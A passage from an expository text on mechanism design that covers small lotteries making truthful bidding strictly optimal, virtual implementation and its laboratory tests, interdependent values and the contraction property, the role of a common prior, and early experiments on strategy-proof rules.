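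Every type therefore reports truthfully in every Bayesian equilibrium, on any type space. Bergemann and Morris show more generally that, for any mechanism, the rationalizable reports for a given payoff type are exactly those that a player with that payoff type could send in some equilibrium on some type space. They note that with private values, making truth-telling strictly dominant is enough for full implementation.

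The bidders don't need a common prior to report truthfully. Ann can think that her value and Bob's are correlated while Bob thinks they are independent, a pair of beliefs that no common prior could produce, and both still report truthfully. Bob also reports truthfully if he is wrongly certain that Ann's value is above some level, a belief that was enough to keep him out of an auction with a reserve. The bidders don't have to be in equilibrium either.

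Whitmeyer's direct mechanism, by contrast, depends on the prior, because its extra payments are bets between the participants. Suppose Ann's and Bob's values are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they report a and b. The designer adds k(a − ½)(b − ½) to Ann's payoff and takes the same amount from Bob's. If Bob is truthful, b averages ½, so Ann's bet averages zero whatever she reports. If Bob reports 1 too often, Ann gains by reporting 1, which costs Bob money and gives him a reason to report 1 less often. When the stakes k are large, both must report 1 almost exactly half the time. Whitmeyer starts from a mechanism in which truth-telling is already a strict equilibrium, and shows that this strictness rules out the remaining lies, which keep those frequencies.

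Such bets can also help with mechanisms that aren't strategy-proof, but they have to be large to remove the bad equilibria, and the larger they are, the more a small mistake about the prior matters. For example, if Ann thinks Bob will report 1 with probability 0.6, reporting 1 instead of 0 gains her 0.1k from the bet, and if k is large she reports 1 whatever her value is. The lottery avoids this problem because its stakes are small and it doesn't use a prior.

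### Which rules a small change can make strict

Escudé and Sinander show that this is possible for every strategy-proof rule in a broad setting, not only for an auction that gives the good to the highest bidder. In their setting, values are private, each participant's private information is a single number, called their type, and participants can pay money. Participants with higher types are also assumed to gain more from any increase in what they receive.

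Fix the other bidders' reports, and let X(t) be Ann's probability of getting the painting if she reports t, and P(t) her expected payment. By a standard result, a rule is strategy-proof if and only if X never falls as t rises and the payments satisfy the envelope formula,

P(t) = P(0) + tX(t) − ∫₀ᵗ X(s) ds.

By the formula, a truthful bidder's payoff rises with her value at the rate X(t), her chance of winning. If that chance is 30%, a one-cent increase in her value raises her payoff by 0.3 cents.

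Escudé and Sinander prove that a rule is strictly strategy-proof if and only if the payments satisfy the same formula and X is strictly increasing. The reason is easy to see in an auction. With these payments, a bidder with value t who reports r loses

∫ᵣᵗ [X(s) − X(r)] ds.

This is the area between the curve X and a horizontal line at height X(r). In a second-price auction, X is 0 below the highest rival bid and 1 above it. If that bid isn't between r and t, the curve is flat there, so the area is zero and the bidder loses nothing by lying. In the lottery, X is a straight line with slope 1/I, so the region is a triangle with area (t − r)²/(2I), the loss calculated earlier.

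On every flat stretch of X, some bidder is indifferent between the reports. A designer can remove the flat stretches by adding a small amount of any strictly increasing curve. Escudé and Sinander do this as follows.

1. Start with any strategy-proof rule, and choose a small probability δ.
2. With probability 1 − δ, allocate the good as the original rule would.
3. With probability δ, hold a lottery in which a bidder who reports t wins with probability (t + 1) divided by the sum of everyone's (t + 1).
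4. Each bidder's overall chance of winning now rises strictly with their report, because a curve that never falls plus a curve that always rises gives one that always rises.
5. Recalculate the payments with the envelope formula, leaving P(0) as it was.

No bidder's chance of winning changes by more than δ. Write L(t) for the chance of winning the lottery. In an ordinary auction, the change in a bidder's expected payment is

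δ ∫₀ᵗ {[L(t) − L(s)] − [X(t) − X(s)]} ds.

Each square bracket lies between 0 and 1, and so does t, so the expected payment also changes by at most δ. For more general payoffs, Escudé and Sinander show that, under two continuity conditions, the change in payments can still be as small as the designer likes. If her objective is continuous in allocations and payments, as average revenue and total value are, she can get as close as she wants to its value under the original rule.

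For example, a seller using Myerson's auction earns about 0.417 with two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1]. If she replaces it with the lottery of Bergemann and Morris 5% of the time, she earns 0.404.

The idea also works for public decisions. In the earlier example, Ann and Bob would each gain 5 from a project but block it because each reports a loss of 6. Suppose values lie between −10 and 10. With probability 0.05, the designer picks one of them at random, draws a price uniformly from that range, and builds the project if that person's report is at least as high as the price. That person then pays the price, or receives money if the price is negative. Reporting −6 instead of 5 now lowers a person's expected payoff by at least 0.05 × 11²/80, or about 0.076, even when the other person is lying.

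If the seller never sells to anyone, every equilibrium has the intended outcome, but truth-telling can't be strictly best because reports have no effect. Escudé and Sinander point out that the seller could get the same result in strictly dominant strategies by giving each bidder only one possible action. The revelation principle therefore fails for strict strategy-proofness, since a rule that can be implemented in strictly dominant strategies may not make truthful reporting strictly best.

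### What the lottery costs

When the lottery takes place, the painting may go to the wrong person or to nobody. Under Bergemann and Morris's rule, it remains unsold with probability ε(1 − v̄), where v̄ is the bidders' average value. They mention a version that always sells the painting, in which each bidder's chance in the lottery is their report divided by the sum of all the reports. But truthful bidding is not strictly best in this version if Bob reports 0, because Ann is then certain to win the lottery with any positive report and loses nothing by exaggerating. Escudé and Sinander's lottery fixes this by adding 1 to each report.

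The table compares the two lotteries for two bidders with independent values uniform on [0, 1], when the lottery takes place 5% of the time and there is no reserve price.

| | Second-price auction alone | With the lottery of Bergemann and Morris | With the lottery of Escudé and Sinander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue | 0.333 | 0.325 | 0.319 |
| Average value to the person who gets the painting (0 if unsold) | 0.667 | 0.650 | 0.660 |
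| Chance that it remains unsold | 0 | 2.5% | 0 |
| Chance that the bidder with the lower value gets it | 0 | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Cost of bidding 0 with value 0.6 against a rival bid of 1 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.0018 |

The lottery that always sells wastes less of the painting's value, but it earns the seller less and gives bidders a weaker incentive to be truthful. Even a bidder who reports 0 has a good chance of winning the painting, so there is less to gain from reporting a higher value.

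In both cases the cost to the seller and the penalty for lying are proportional to the probability of the lottery, so she can't reduce one without the other. The penalty is also proportional to the square of the size of the lie. Even if the seller ran Bergemann and Morris's lottery every time, a bidder with value 0.6 would lose only 0.0009 by reporting 0.54. Small lies do little harm, because they change the winner only when the bids are close. The large lies in the bad equilibria matter much more, and a penalty of $45 on a $10,000 painting may or may not be enough to deter a bidder. With 20 bidders instead of two, the penalty would be $4.50.

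A penalty this small doesn't stop bidders from paying each other to bid low. In the earlier example of collusion, Ann's value was 100, Bob's was 80, and Bob bid zero in return for 30. If possible values run from 0 to 100 and ε is 0.05, bidding zero now costs Bob 0.8, so he still accepts the deal. Bidders who meet every month can also take turns winning, because truth-telling is dominant only within a single auction.

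The seller also has to keep her promise to hold the lottery. Suppose both bidders report 0.8. She would get 0.8 from the auction and 0.32 on average from the lottery, so after seeing the reports she would want to say the draw had chosen the auction even if it hadn't. The bidders would have trouble catching her, since an honest seller with ε = 0.05 has a 36% chance of going 20 auctions without a lottery. If they are sure that she will never hold it, the penalties for untruthful bids disappear and the untruthful equilibria return. Drawing in public before opening the bids would solve this.

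The bidders don't have to know ε or agree on it. Truth-telling is best in the auction and strictly best in the lottery, so any positive probability of the lottery makes it strictly best overall. The rule replaces assumptions about what bidders believe about one another with a weak assumption about what they believe about the seller.

### Bidders that learn

Small incentives may work better on software. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) studies algorithms that bid for advertisers in a long series of auctions and shift towards the bids that would have earned the most so far. Each of the two bidders has a fixed value and never bids above it.

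Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan found that in repeated second-price auctions, the algorithm with the lower value doesn't learn to bid truthfully. The higher-value algorithm soon learns to bid above the other's value. After that, the lower-value algorithm loses no matter what it bids, so it gets no feedback that would raise its bids, and on average they settle below its value. The seller's revenue falls because the lower bid sets the price. Aggarwal and colleagues show that the same thing happens in deterministic truthful auctions generally, unless the lower-value algorithm learns faster than the other.

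Mixing in a strictly truthful auction fixes this. The loser now learns a little from every round, and over enough rounds both algorithms' bids converge to their true values. In the plain auction, the owner with the lower value can also sometimes gain by giving its algorithm a value that is too high, but in the mixed auction the possible gain shrinks towards zero.

The seller must balance fast learning against the loss from the lottery. If she uses the same rule in all T rounds, her total loss compared with truthful bidding in a second-price auction grows roughly as T^(3/4). If she starts with a strictly truthful auction and later switches to the second-price auction, the loss grows only as √T. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 instead of 32,000 over a million rounds. She must fix the date of the switch in advance so that no bidder can influence it.

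The change of rule works because the algorithms keep what they have learned. The lottery has to remain for people who think about the current rules, because after the change they would notice that truthful bidding was no longer strictly best, and the untruthful equilibria would be possible again.

### Virtual implementation

Economists call a rule virtually implementable if some mechanism makes every equilibrium produce the intended outcome with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen studied virtual implementation in Nash equilibrium in 1991, and Jain and Lombardi (2018) describe the results as permissive, meaning that a designer can virtually implement a great many rules.

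The best-known result, from Abreu and Matsushima's *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (1992), is stronger. If participants know each other's preferences, there are at least three of them, and preferences meet very weak conditions, a designer can virtually implement any rule that selects one outcome in each case. Only the intended behaviour survives repeated deletion of dominated strategies. The mechanisms are finite, unlike those in earlier work that relied on devices such as integer games, in which participants compete to name the highest number and nobody has a best reply.

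Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, explain the method with a simple game. Two players each choose red or blue. Each gets 480 points if both choose red, 240 if both choose blue, and nothing if they differ. Left alone, people choose red. A planner who wants blue can divide the game into 100 pieces, each worth a hundredth of the points, and have each player submit all 100 choices at once. The player who chooses red earliest in the sequence loses 5 points, and both lose 5 if they tie.

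1. Suppose a player starts with red. If the other also starts with red, changing the first choice to blue loses 4.8 points but avoids the fine of 5.
2. If the other starts with blue, the same change gains 2.4 points and can't increase the fine.
3. Starting with red is therefore dominated. Once both players know that neither will do it, the same argument applies to the second choice, then the third, and so on to the hundredth.

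Both players choose blue throughout, and nobody ever pays the fine. With more pieces, an even smaller fine would do.

Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, doubted that real people would follow a hundred steps of this reasoning, and expected them to choose red. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, answered that conventional decision theory accepts this kind of reasoning. Arguments about common knowledge of rationality can become paradoxical when a player sees an opponent act irrationally, but that can't happen here because everyone chooses at the same time.

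Sefton and Yavaş examined the dispute in a laboratory experiment, with a fine of 90 points and 4, 8 or 12 pieces. With 8 or 12 pieces, the theory predicts only all-blue submissions, but only about one in thirty submissions was all blue in the last seven rounds. People typically chose blue three or four times and then red, however many pieces there were. All-blue play was common only with four pieces, where the theory allows many other equilibria. In a second game, where blue was better for both players but riskier, the mechanism worked better and adding pieces helped, though the theory still predicted behaviour poorly.

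Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, repeated the first game with ten pieces and slightly different payoffs. About 95% of the submissions were undominated, so most people took the first step of the reasoning. Few took all ten steps, and only 15% of the games ended in the predicted outcome.

This seems encouraging for the lottery auction, which needs only one step. A bidder doesn't have to work out what her rivals will do, or whether they are rational. But in the experiment by Katok and colleagues, a player who made a dominated choice lost at least 10 points out of a maximum of 200. In the lottery auction with ε = 0.05, a bidder with value 0.6 may lose less than 1% of that value by bidding nothing. People who avoid a dominated choice when they would lose 5% of the prize may not notice a much smaller loss.

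*Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms* (Arya, Glover and Young, 1995) gives conditions under which a simpler mechanism needs only two rounds of deletion. Participants choose from a small set of messages, which doesn't grow as the approximation gets closer.

Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust virtual implementation*, look for a single mechanism that works on every type space. They hoped that a designer who can't rely on the participants' beliefs would end up with simple mechanisms. Their general mechanism is complicated, because participants report their types many times and small rewards discourage anyone from being the first to contradict an earlier message. But in the private-value auction the mechanism is simple, since each bidder reports one number.

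Escudé and Sinander note that in their setting, a designer can virtually implement a rule for all beliefs if and only if it is strategy-proof. Their construction shows that strategy-proofness is enough. It is also necessary, because a small enough change to a rule can't remove the gain from lying. In the direct version of the first-price auction, Ann gained 0.15 by reporting 0.5 instead of her value of 0.8 when Bob reported 0.4. If a modified rule changes her payoff from each report by at most 0.07, she still gains at least 0.01 from that lie, so she lies if she is certain that Bob will report 0.4.

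## How far the result extends when bidders' values depend on one another

In the lottery auction, each bidder has a single best report only because values are private. If Bob knows something that affects what the painting is worth to Ann, her best report depends on whether his is true. Truth-telling can still be the only outcome whatever the bidders believe, but only if each bidder's value depends mostly on their own information.

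Bergemann and Morris measure this dependence with a single number, γ, in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms*. There are I bidders, each with a type θᵢ between 0 and 1, and bidder i's value for the good is

θᵢ + γ Σ θⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other bidders. Values are private when γ is 0, and the good is worth the same to everyone when γ is 1. If the types of Ann, Bob and Carol are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and γ is 0.3, the painting is worth 0.78 to Ann, 0.64 to Bob and 0.5 to Carol.

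Such a weight can come from noisy information. Suppose a painting's value to each of two bidders, Ann and Bob, is the sum of a common part, such as its resale price, and a personal part, and each bidder sees one noisy signal of their own value. Ann can't separate the two parts in her signal, but she can learn something about the common part from Bob's. If the common part, the personal parts and the noise are all normally distributed with the same variance, Bergemann and Morris's formula gives γ = 0.2. If the noise has ten times the variance of the other parts, γ is 0.43, and if it has a tenth, γ is 0.03.

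### Why no efficient rule is strategy-proof

Suppose two bidders have γ = 0.5. The bidder with the higher type values the painting more, so an efficient rule must give it to that bidder. Suppose such a rule were strategy-proof, and Bob reports s. Ann wins if she reports more than s. The extra amount p that she pays for winning can't vary with her report, or she would choose the cheapest winning report.

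1. If her type is just above s, she must want to win. Her value is about s + 0.5w, where w is Bob's true type, so p can't be more than that.
2. If her type is just below s, she must want to lose, so p can't be less than s + 0.5w.
3. The price must therefore equal s + 0.5w for every type w that Bob might have. But the seller sees only s, so she can't set such a price.

The same argument works for any nonzero γ. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) notes that, in practice, one bidder's misreport can make the auctioneer overcharge another.

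The generalized Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule keeps the weaker property of ex post incentive compatibility. It gives the painting to the bidder with the highest report, at a price of m + γ Σ θⱼ, where m is the highest rival report and the sum is over all rivals' reports. This is what the painting would be worth to the winner if their own type were m. If the others are truthful, Ann gains θ − m by winning, where θ is her type, so she wants to win exactly when her type is the highest. In the example with three bidders, she pays 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58 and gains 0.2. But if Bob reports 0.58 instead of 0.4, the price rises to 0.814 and she loses 0.034 by telling the truth.

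This works for any γ up to 1. When γ is above 1, the bidder with the lowest type values the painting most, so an efficient rule would have to make Ann less likely to win as her value rose, which would give her a reason to lie.

The seller now needs to know γ to calculate the price. With two bidders, she can avoid this by running an ordinary second-price auction, though the bidders then have to know γ. Whatever their types, it is an equilibrium for each to bid (1 + γ)θ, the painting's value to a bidder whose rival has the same type.

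### When private information has several dimensions

The generalized rule also requires each bidder's information to be a single number. Suppose Ann knows the painting's resale price, which matters to Bob too, and how much she would enjoy owning it, which matters only to her. Her value is the sum of the two, and Bob's is the resale price plus his own enjoyment, which is 0.2.

If the resale price is 0.6 and Ann would get no enjoyment from the painting, it is worth 0.6 to her and 0.8 to Bob, so he should get it. If the resale price is 0.2 and her enjoyment is worth 0.4, it is worth 0.6 to her and 0.4 to Bob, so she should get it. Ann's value is 0.6 in both cases, so her preferences are the same, and the seller can get her to report both correctly only by making her exactly indifferent between winning and losing. But then, if the resale price were 0.61 and she got no enjoyment, she would prefer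 to win and would report the second case, although Bob should get the painting.

Philippe Jehiel, Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn, Benny Moldovanu and William Zame proved a much more general result in 2006. When private information has several dimensions, for almost all ways values could depend on it, no rule that responds to the reports is ex post incentive compatible. Bergemann and Morris reply that many natural cases are exceptions, since economic models often have special structure. If everyone has the same interests, for example, nobody has a reason to mislead the others, however complicated their information. They also give an example with a two-dimensional public good, where symmetry between people and between the two dimensions makes suitable payments possible. Still, everything below assumes that an ex post incentive compatible rule exists, which is often not the case when information has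 several dimensions.

### Bad equilibria that use reasonable bids

With private values, untruthful equilibria of a second-price auction can be dismissed because they all require some bidder to make a dominated bid. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, show that this argument fails when values are interdependent.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and two bidders, Ann and Bob, take part in a second-price auction. Both make the efficient bid of 1.5θ unless their type is between 0.4 and 0.6. In that range, Ann bids 0.6 + 0.5θ and Bob bids 0.4 + 0.5θ, so Ann always wins when both types are in that range. If her type is 0.42 and Bob's is 0.58, she bids 0.81 and he bids 0.69. She pays 0.69 for a painting worth 0.71 to her. It is worth 0.79 to Bob, but he would have to pay 0.81 to win it.

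Neither Ann nor Bob wants to change their bid even after learning the other's type, so this is an ex post equilibrium. Both bids are also undominated. Ann's value could be from 0.42 to 0.92 depending on Bob's type, and a bid of 0.81 is sensible if she thinks he bids high only when his type is high.

Chung and Ely rule out such bids by repeatedly deleting dominated strategies. Once Ann knows which bids Bob would never make with a given type, she can infer more about his type from the price, which makes more of her own bids dominated. With two bidders, any order of deletion that eventually removes every dominated strategy ends at the efficient outcome, provided that each bidder's information affects their own value more than the other bidder's. That condition is not enough with three or more bidders.

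### How lies shrink in the public-good example

Bergemann and Morris show where the limit comes from with a public good. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol own farms along a river and are choosing the height of a flood wall. Each has private information about the risk, and each unit of height is worth θᵢ + γ Σ θⱼ to farmer i. A wall of height x costs x²/2, so the best height is (1 + γ(I − 1)) times the sum of all the types. The generalized rule builds to that height, using the reports. It charges a farmer who reports θ′ᵢ the same factor times

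γθ′ᵢ Σ θ′ⱼ + θ′ᵢ²/2.

Suppose Ann's type is θᵢ, and she expects the others to have types θⱼ and report θ′ⱼ. Leaving out the common factor, her payoff is

(θᵢ + γ Σ θⱼ)(θ′ᵢ + Σ θ′ⱼ) − γθ′ᵢ Σ θ′ⱼ − θ′ᵢ²/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to her own report to zero gives her best reply,

θ′ᵢ = θᵢ + γ Σ (θⱼ − θ′ⱼ).

A bidder's only best reply to truthful reports is to report truthfully herself, but if she expects the others to lie, she adjusts her report to offset their lies. With γ = 0.3, for example, she understates by 0.06 if she thinks Bob and Carol will each overstate by 0.1.

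Now suppose nothing is known about the farmers' beliefs, except that they are rational and that this is common knowledge.

1. Before any reasoning, each report could be wrong by as much as 1.
2. Ann expects the other two to be wrong by at most 2 in total, so no best reply of hers is wrong by more than 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The same holds for Bob and Carol.
3. She knows this about them, so she expects a total error of at most 1.2, and her own best reply is wrong by at most 0.36.
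4. After k rounds, nobody's report is wrong by more than 0.6ᵏ.

After k rounds, the largest lie that can survive is (γ(I − 1))ᵏ. This limit shrinks to zero if γ is below 1/(I − 1), so only truthful reports are rationalizable. The table shows the limit for three farmers.

| γ | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Rounds until no lie exceeds 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
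| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.008 | Almost 0 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.006 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.349 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Never |

The theorem holds for both γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.45, but people must reason through many more rounds of deletion when γ = 0.45. Few participants in the experiments on Abreu and Matsushima's mechanisms worked through ten rounds, and hardly anyone would work through 44. A designer should therefore want γ well below the limit.

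The flood-wall mechanism works without a lottery because the wall's height, like the park's size, depends on every report. In an auction, a report often doesn't change the outcome, so with two bidders there is still an equilibrium in which Ann always reports 1 and Bob always reports 0. The seller can eliminate it by running the lottery with a small probability ε, as with private values, and adding γθ′ᵢ Σ θ′ⱼ/I to each bidder's payment in the lottery. Every bidder then has a single best reply to any given types and reports of the others, the same one as in the flood-wall example, and the lies shrink in the same way.

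### The contraction property

The general condition behind these examples is the contraction property. Write hᵢ(θ) for the number that summarises how everyone's types affect person i, such as θᵢ + γ Σ θⱼ. Take any set of reports that people might make, in which at least one report is a lie. The property requires that for some person i, with some type θᵢ and some lie θ′ᵢ in the set,

θᵢ − θ′ᵢ and hᵢ(θ) − hᵢ(θ′) have the same sign,

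whatever types the others have and whichever reports in the set they make. In other words, somebody's lie is too large for the others' lies to cancel out. If Ann overstates her type by that much, the reports always exaggerate her value, so she gains by moving her report slightly towards the truth. Her original lie is therefore never a best reply, and it drops out. The same reasoning then applies to the lies that remain.

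Bergemann and Morris prove that if a rule has the contraction property and makes truth-telling strictly best whenever the others are truthful, then only truthful reports are rationalizable. Their proof assumes that a higher hᵢ always shifts a person's preferences in the same direction.

The condition is easier to check when hᵢ is a weighted sum of types, with weight γᵢⱼ on person j's type and weight 1 on person i's own. The contraction property then holds if and only if the matrix of absolute values |γᵢⱼ|, with zeros on the diagonal, has a largest eigenvalue below 1. If every γᵢⱼ equals γ, the largest eigenvalue is |γ|(I − 1), so the condition becomes |γ| < 1/(I − 1). This means |γ| must be below 0.5 with three people and below 0.05 with 21. As Chung and Ely describe it, a bidder's own information must affect their value more than everyone else's information put together.

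The result can fail when people depend heavily on one another, but one person can depend heavily on another if the reverse dependence is weak enough. With two people, the eigenvalue is the square root of γ₁₂ × γ₂₁. Suppose Bob is a hydrologist, and Ann gives his information three times the weight of her own, while he gives hers a weight of only 0.2. The eigenvalue is √0.6, or about 0.77, so both still report truthfully. Ann's lies could be three times as large as Bob's, but his could be only a fifth as large as hers, so the possible lies shrink for both.

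### Beyond the limit

At or above the limit, different types can have exactly the same preferences. Suppose there are three bidders and γ is 0.5, and each bidder is certain that both rivals' types equal 1 minus their own. A bidder with type 0 thinks the painting is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. A bidder with type 1 thinks it is worth 1 + 0 = 1, and so does every type in between. For a general γ, type θᵢ has to be certain that every rival's type is

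1/2 + (1/2 − θᵢ)/(γ(I − 1)).

This is always between 0 and 1 if γ(I − 1) is at least 1. If γ is 0.3, a bidder with type 0 would have to believe that the rivals' types are 1.33, which is impossible.

No mechanism can separate bidders with these beliefs. Suppose every type of Bob and Carol might send a certain message. Ann can then believe that they send it and have the types just described. Whatever her own type, she has the same preferences and expects the same messages, so the same reply is best. Some message therefore survives every round of deletion for all her types. Bergemann and Morris conclude that no mechanism can guarantee the right outcome under all beliefs, however many extra messages it allows. Their proof covers rules in which any difference in a bidder's type changes the outcome for some reports of the others.

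With private values, a designer could get around ties by accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome. In *Robust virtual implementation*, Bergemann and Morris show that this doesn't help when γ is at least 1/(I − 1), because any two of a bidder's types then share a message in every mechanism. If a mechanism comes within ε of the intended outcome for both types, the two intended outcomes are within 2ε of each other. If this is possible for every ε > 0, they must be identical. The designer therefore can't even approximate a rule that responds to the reports.

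Below the limit, the mechanism in *Robust virtual implementation* can separate bidders' types in stages. With three bidders and γ = 0.3, a bidder with type θ could think the painting is worth anything from θ to θ + 0.6, so choices between the painting and money can separate types more than 0.6 apart. The mechanism also lets Ann choose again, but her second choice counts only if she has correctly guessed the others' first choices. Since those choices narrow down the others' types, her second choice can separate types more than 0.36 apart, and later choices can separate types that are closer still.

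Abreu and Matsushima's results are much more permissive because their designer knows the bidders' beliefs. If everyone knows that types are independent and average 0.5, a bidder with type θ expects a value of θ + 0.5γ(I − 1), which differs for every type, whatever γ is.

The limit doesn't depend on strict dominance either. Chung and Ely found it when they deleted weakly dominated strategies in generalized Vickrey auctions, but they left open whether some indirect auction might do better. *Robust virtual implementation* rules this out for finite and other well-behaved mechanisms.

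### What the common prior contributes

The beliefs behind these failures can be odd. Suppose three farmers all have type 0.5, and γ is 0.6. Ann is certain that Bob and Carol will report 0, so her best reply is 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1, and she reports 1, the highest report allowed. She thinks Bob and Carol are each certain that the other two will report 1, which would make 0 a best reply. But Bob and Carol reason just as Ann does, so all three report 1 and the wall is twice as high as it should be.

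These beliefs can't come from a common prior, because in every possible case somebody is certain of something false. For example, if Ann were right, Bob and Carol would both report 0, and each would be certain that the other was reporting 1.

*The role of the common prior in robust implementation* (Bergemann and Morris, 2008) studies the public-good example when the farmers share a prior, whatever that prior is. If γ is between 0 and 1, every equilibrium gives the right outcome, even when γ is above 1/(I − 1). If γ is negative, the common prior makes no difference, and the earlier limit still applies.

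Let mᵢ be the amount by which person i overstates their type, with mᵢ negative if they understate it. By the best-reply formula, mᵢ equals −γ times the total amount by which person i expects the others to overstate theirs.

1. Multiply both sides by mᵢ and average over the common prior. The average of mᵢ² equals −γ times the average of mᵢ times the others' total.
2. Add up these equations for everyone. Let S be the sum of the averages of mᵢ², and let T be the average of the squared total of all the lies. Then S = −γ(T − S), or (1 − γ)S = −γT.
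3. Neither S nor T can be negative. If γ is between 0 and 1, the left side is therefore at least zero and the right side is at most zero, so both are zero and nobody lies.

The common prior matters in step 2. Ann's and Bob's equations both contain the average of her lie times his. Under a common prior, the two averages are the same number. Without one, Ann can expect Bob's lies to offset hers while he expects hers to offset his, and both can be wrong. Limits on what people can report don't affect the conclusion, because they only make the lies smaller.

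If γ is positive, lies are strategic substitutes: the more the others overstate, the more Ann wants to understate. Two people's lies can support each other by going in opposite directions, but among three or more people, at least two must lie in the same direction if everyone lies. If γ is negative, lies are strategic complements, so Ann wants to overstate when the others do. Everyone can then lie in the same direction, and no disagreement is necessary.

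Suppose three firms bid for a licence that is worth less to each of them the stronger its rivals are. Each firm's value is 2 plus its own type minus 0.6 times the sum of the others' types. Ann's firm has type 0.3, the other two have type 0.2, and everyone knows this, which is a common prior with only one possible case. In the auction with a lottery, all three reporting 1, the highest report allowed, is an equilibrium. The other two overstate their types by 1.6 in total, so Ann's best reply would be 0.3 + 0.6 × 1.6 = 1.26, and she reports 1. The same reasoning leads the others to report 1. Ann's firm values the licence most, but the three reports tie, so she wins only a third of the time. The price is 1.8, compared with 1.96 under truthful reports, because high reports from rivals lower the value used to set the price.

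A seller whose bidders have positively related values therefore doesn't need to know their prior, but she benefits if they share one. For truthful equilibria, by contrast, requiring truth-telling under every common prior was as demanding as requiring it under every belief.

### Open bidding instead of a common prior

An ascending auction might align bidders' beliefs without a common prior, because the bidders all see who is still bidding at each price and so learn the same things about one another. Bergemann and Morris (2007), in *An Ascending Auction for Interdependent Values*, study an ascending version of the generalized rule. When γ is too high, the sealed-bid version has several rationalizable outcomes even if the bidders know each other's types, but the ascending version has only one, which is almost efficient.

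To reach that outcome, bidders must reason backwards from the end of the auction, and each must expect the others to act rationally for the rest of it, even after an unexpected bid. The theorem also covers only bidders who know each other's types, so it removes uncertainty about what rivals will do but not about what they know. Competing dealers who have inspected the same painting may come close to meeting this condition, but strangers bidding online don't, so for them the result is only suggestive.

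### Knowing something about beliefs

In the model of signals, a designer usually knows γ because everyone knows how the signals are distributed. That knowledge also restricts what the bidders can reasonably believe about one another, so a designer who knows γ will often know something about their beliefs as well. Bergemann and Morris answer that bidders might get extra information about each other's signals that leaves their values unchanged, though they admit that this story is stark.

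Georgy Artemov, Takashi Kunimoto and Roberto Serrano let the designer use such partial knowledge. *Robust virtual implementation* applies their approach to the linear model. Suppose each bidder assigns every event at least 1 − δ times its uniform probability, and can otherwise believe anything. Only a share δ of the belief can then vary, so the condition becomes γδ < 1/(I − 1). With three bidders and γ = 0.8, the designer can get arbitrarily close to the efficient outcome if δ is below 0.625. When δ is 1, any belief is possible and the condition is again γ < 1/(I − 1).

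Ollár and Penta (2014), in *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions*, use knowledge of beliefs to change the payments. They start with the ex post incentive compatible payments and compensate each person for the part that depends on the others' reports. They then charge a fee equal to the compensation the person should expect given their own report.

For the flood wall, the troublesome part of Ann's payment is γθ′ᵢ Σ θ′ⱼ. Suppose the designer knows that everyone expects the others' types to average 0.5. He refunds this part and charges γθ′ᵢ × 2 × 0.5 instead. Ann's best reply becomes

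θ′ᵢ = θᵢ + γ(the total she expects of the others' types − 1).

A bidder's best report no longer depends on what the others report. If she expects their types to total 1, she tells the truth for any γ, and no bidder needs ten rounds of reasoning.

The drawback is that truth-telling now depends on a bidder's beliefs about the others' types. If γ is 0.8 and she thinks the average type is 0.6, she overstates her own by 0.16 even if the others are truthful, whereas under the original payments she would have told the truth. The designer can compromise by making only half of the change. The largest possible lie then shrinks by a fifth in each round if beliefs are as he assumes, and the same mistake about the average moves her report by 0.08 if the others are truthful.

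A designer who trusts his estimate of the average can therefore overcome strong interdependence without knowing the whole distribution. Ollár and Penta show more generally that common knowledge of a few summary statistics can be enough, and these could come from past data. Their later paper, *A Network Solution to Robust Implementation*, assumes only that people believe the others' types all come from the same distribution, which the designer doesn't know. He can then offer Ann a bet on the difference between Bob's report and Carol's, for example, because she expects that difference to be zero on average if both are truthful. The paper characterises when such knowledge makes full implementation possible if people report only their types.

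## What people do in laboratory tests of strategy-proof rules

The theory assumes that people who have a best report will find it and use it. Since the 1980s, economists have tested this in the laboratory by assigning volunteers values for imaginary goods and paying them according to how well they do. Because the experimenters know everyone's value, they can see who lies, and many people do, even under strategy-proof rules.

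### Early experiments

John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin published an experiment on second-price auctions in 1987, and Kagel and Levin published another in 1993. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, reports that people in these auctions rarely bid their value and usually bid more.

The pivotal mechanism, a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism in which people pay for the loss they cause others, did no better. Saijo and Yamato (2007), in *セキュア遂行* ("Secure Implementation"), report that fewer than half of the choices were truthful in experiments by Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) and by Kawagoe and Mori (2001). Attiyeh and his co-authors wrote that "we do not believe that the pivot mechanism warrants further practical consideration".

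Both rules have many untruthful equilibria, and Saijo and his co-authors wondered whether that was why the rules failed in the laboratory. Secure rules, which have no bad equilibria, could help them find out. They argued that if secure rules also failed, there would be very little hope for any rule. If secure rules worked where other rules failed, comparing the two might reveal the cause.

### A rule with many equilibria and a rule with one

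Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006) made this comparison in *Secure implementation experiments*. Saijo and Yamato, two of the four experimenters, describe the design in a later article. The experiment had 80 subjects in four sessions of 20. Each rule had one session in Tokyo in 1998 and one at Purdue University in Indiana in 2003. Subjects faced a new opponent each round, for eight rounds in Tokyo and ten at Purdue, which gave 180 pairs of choices for each rule.

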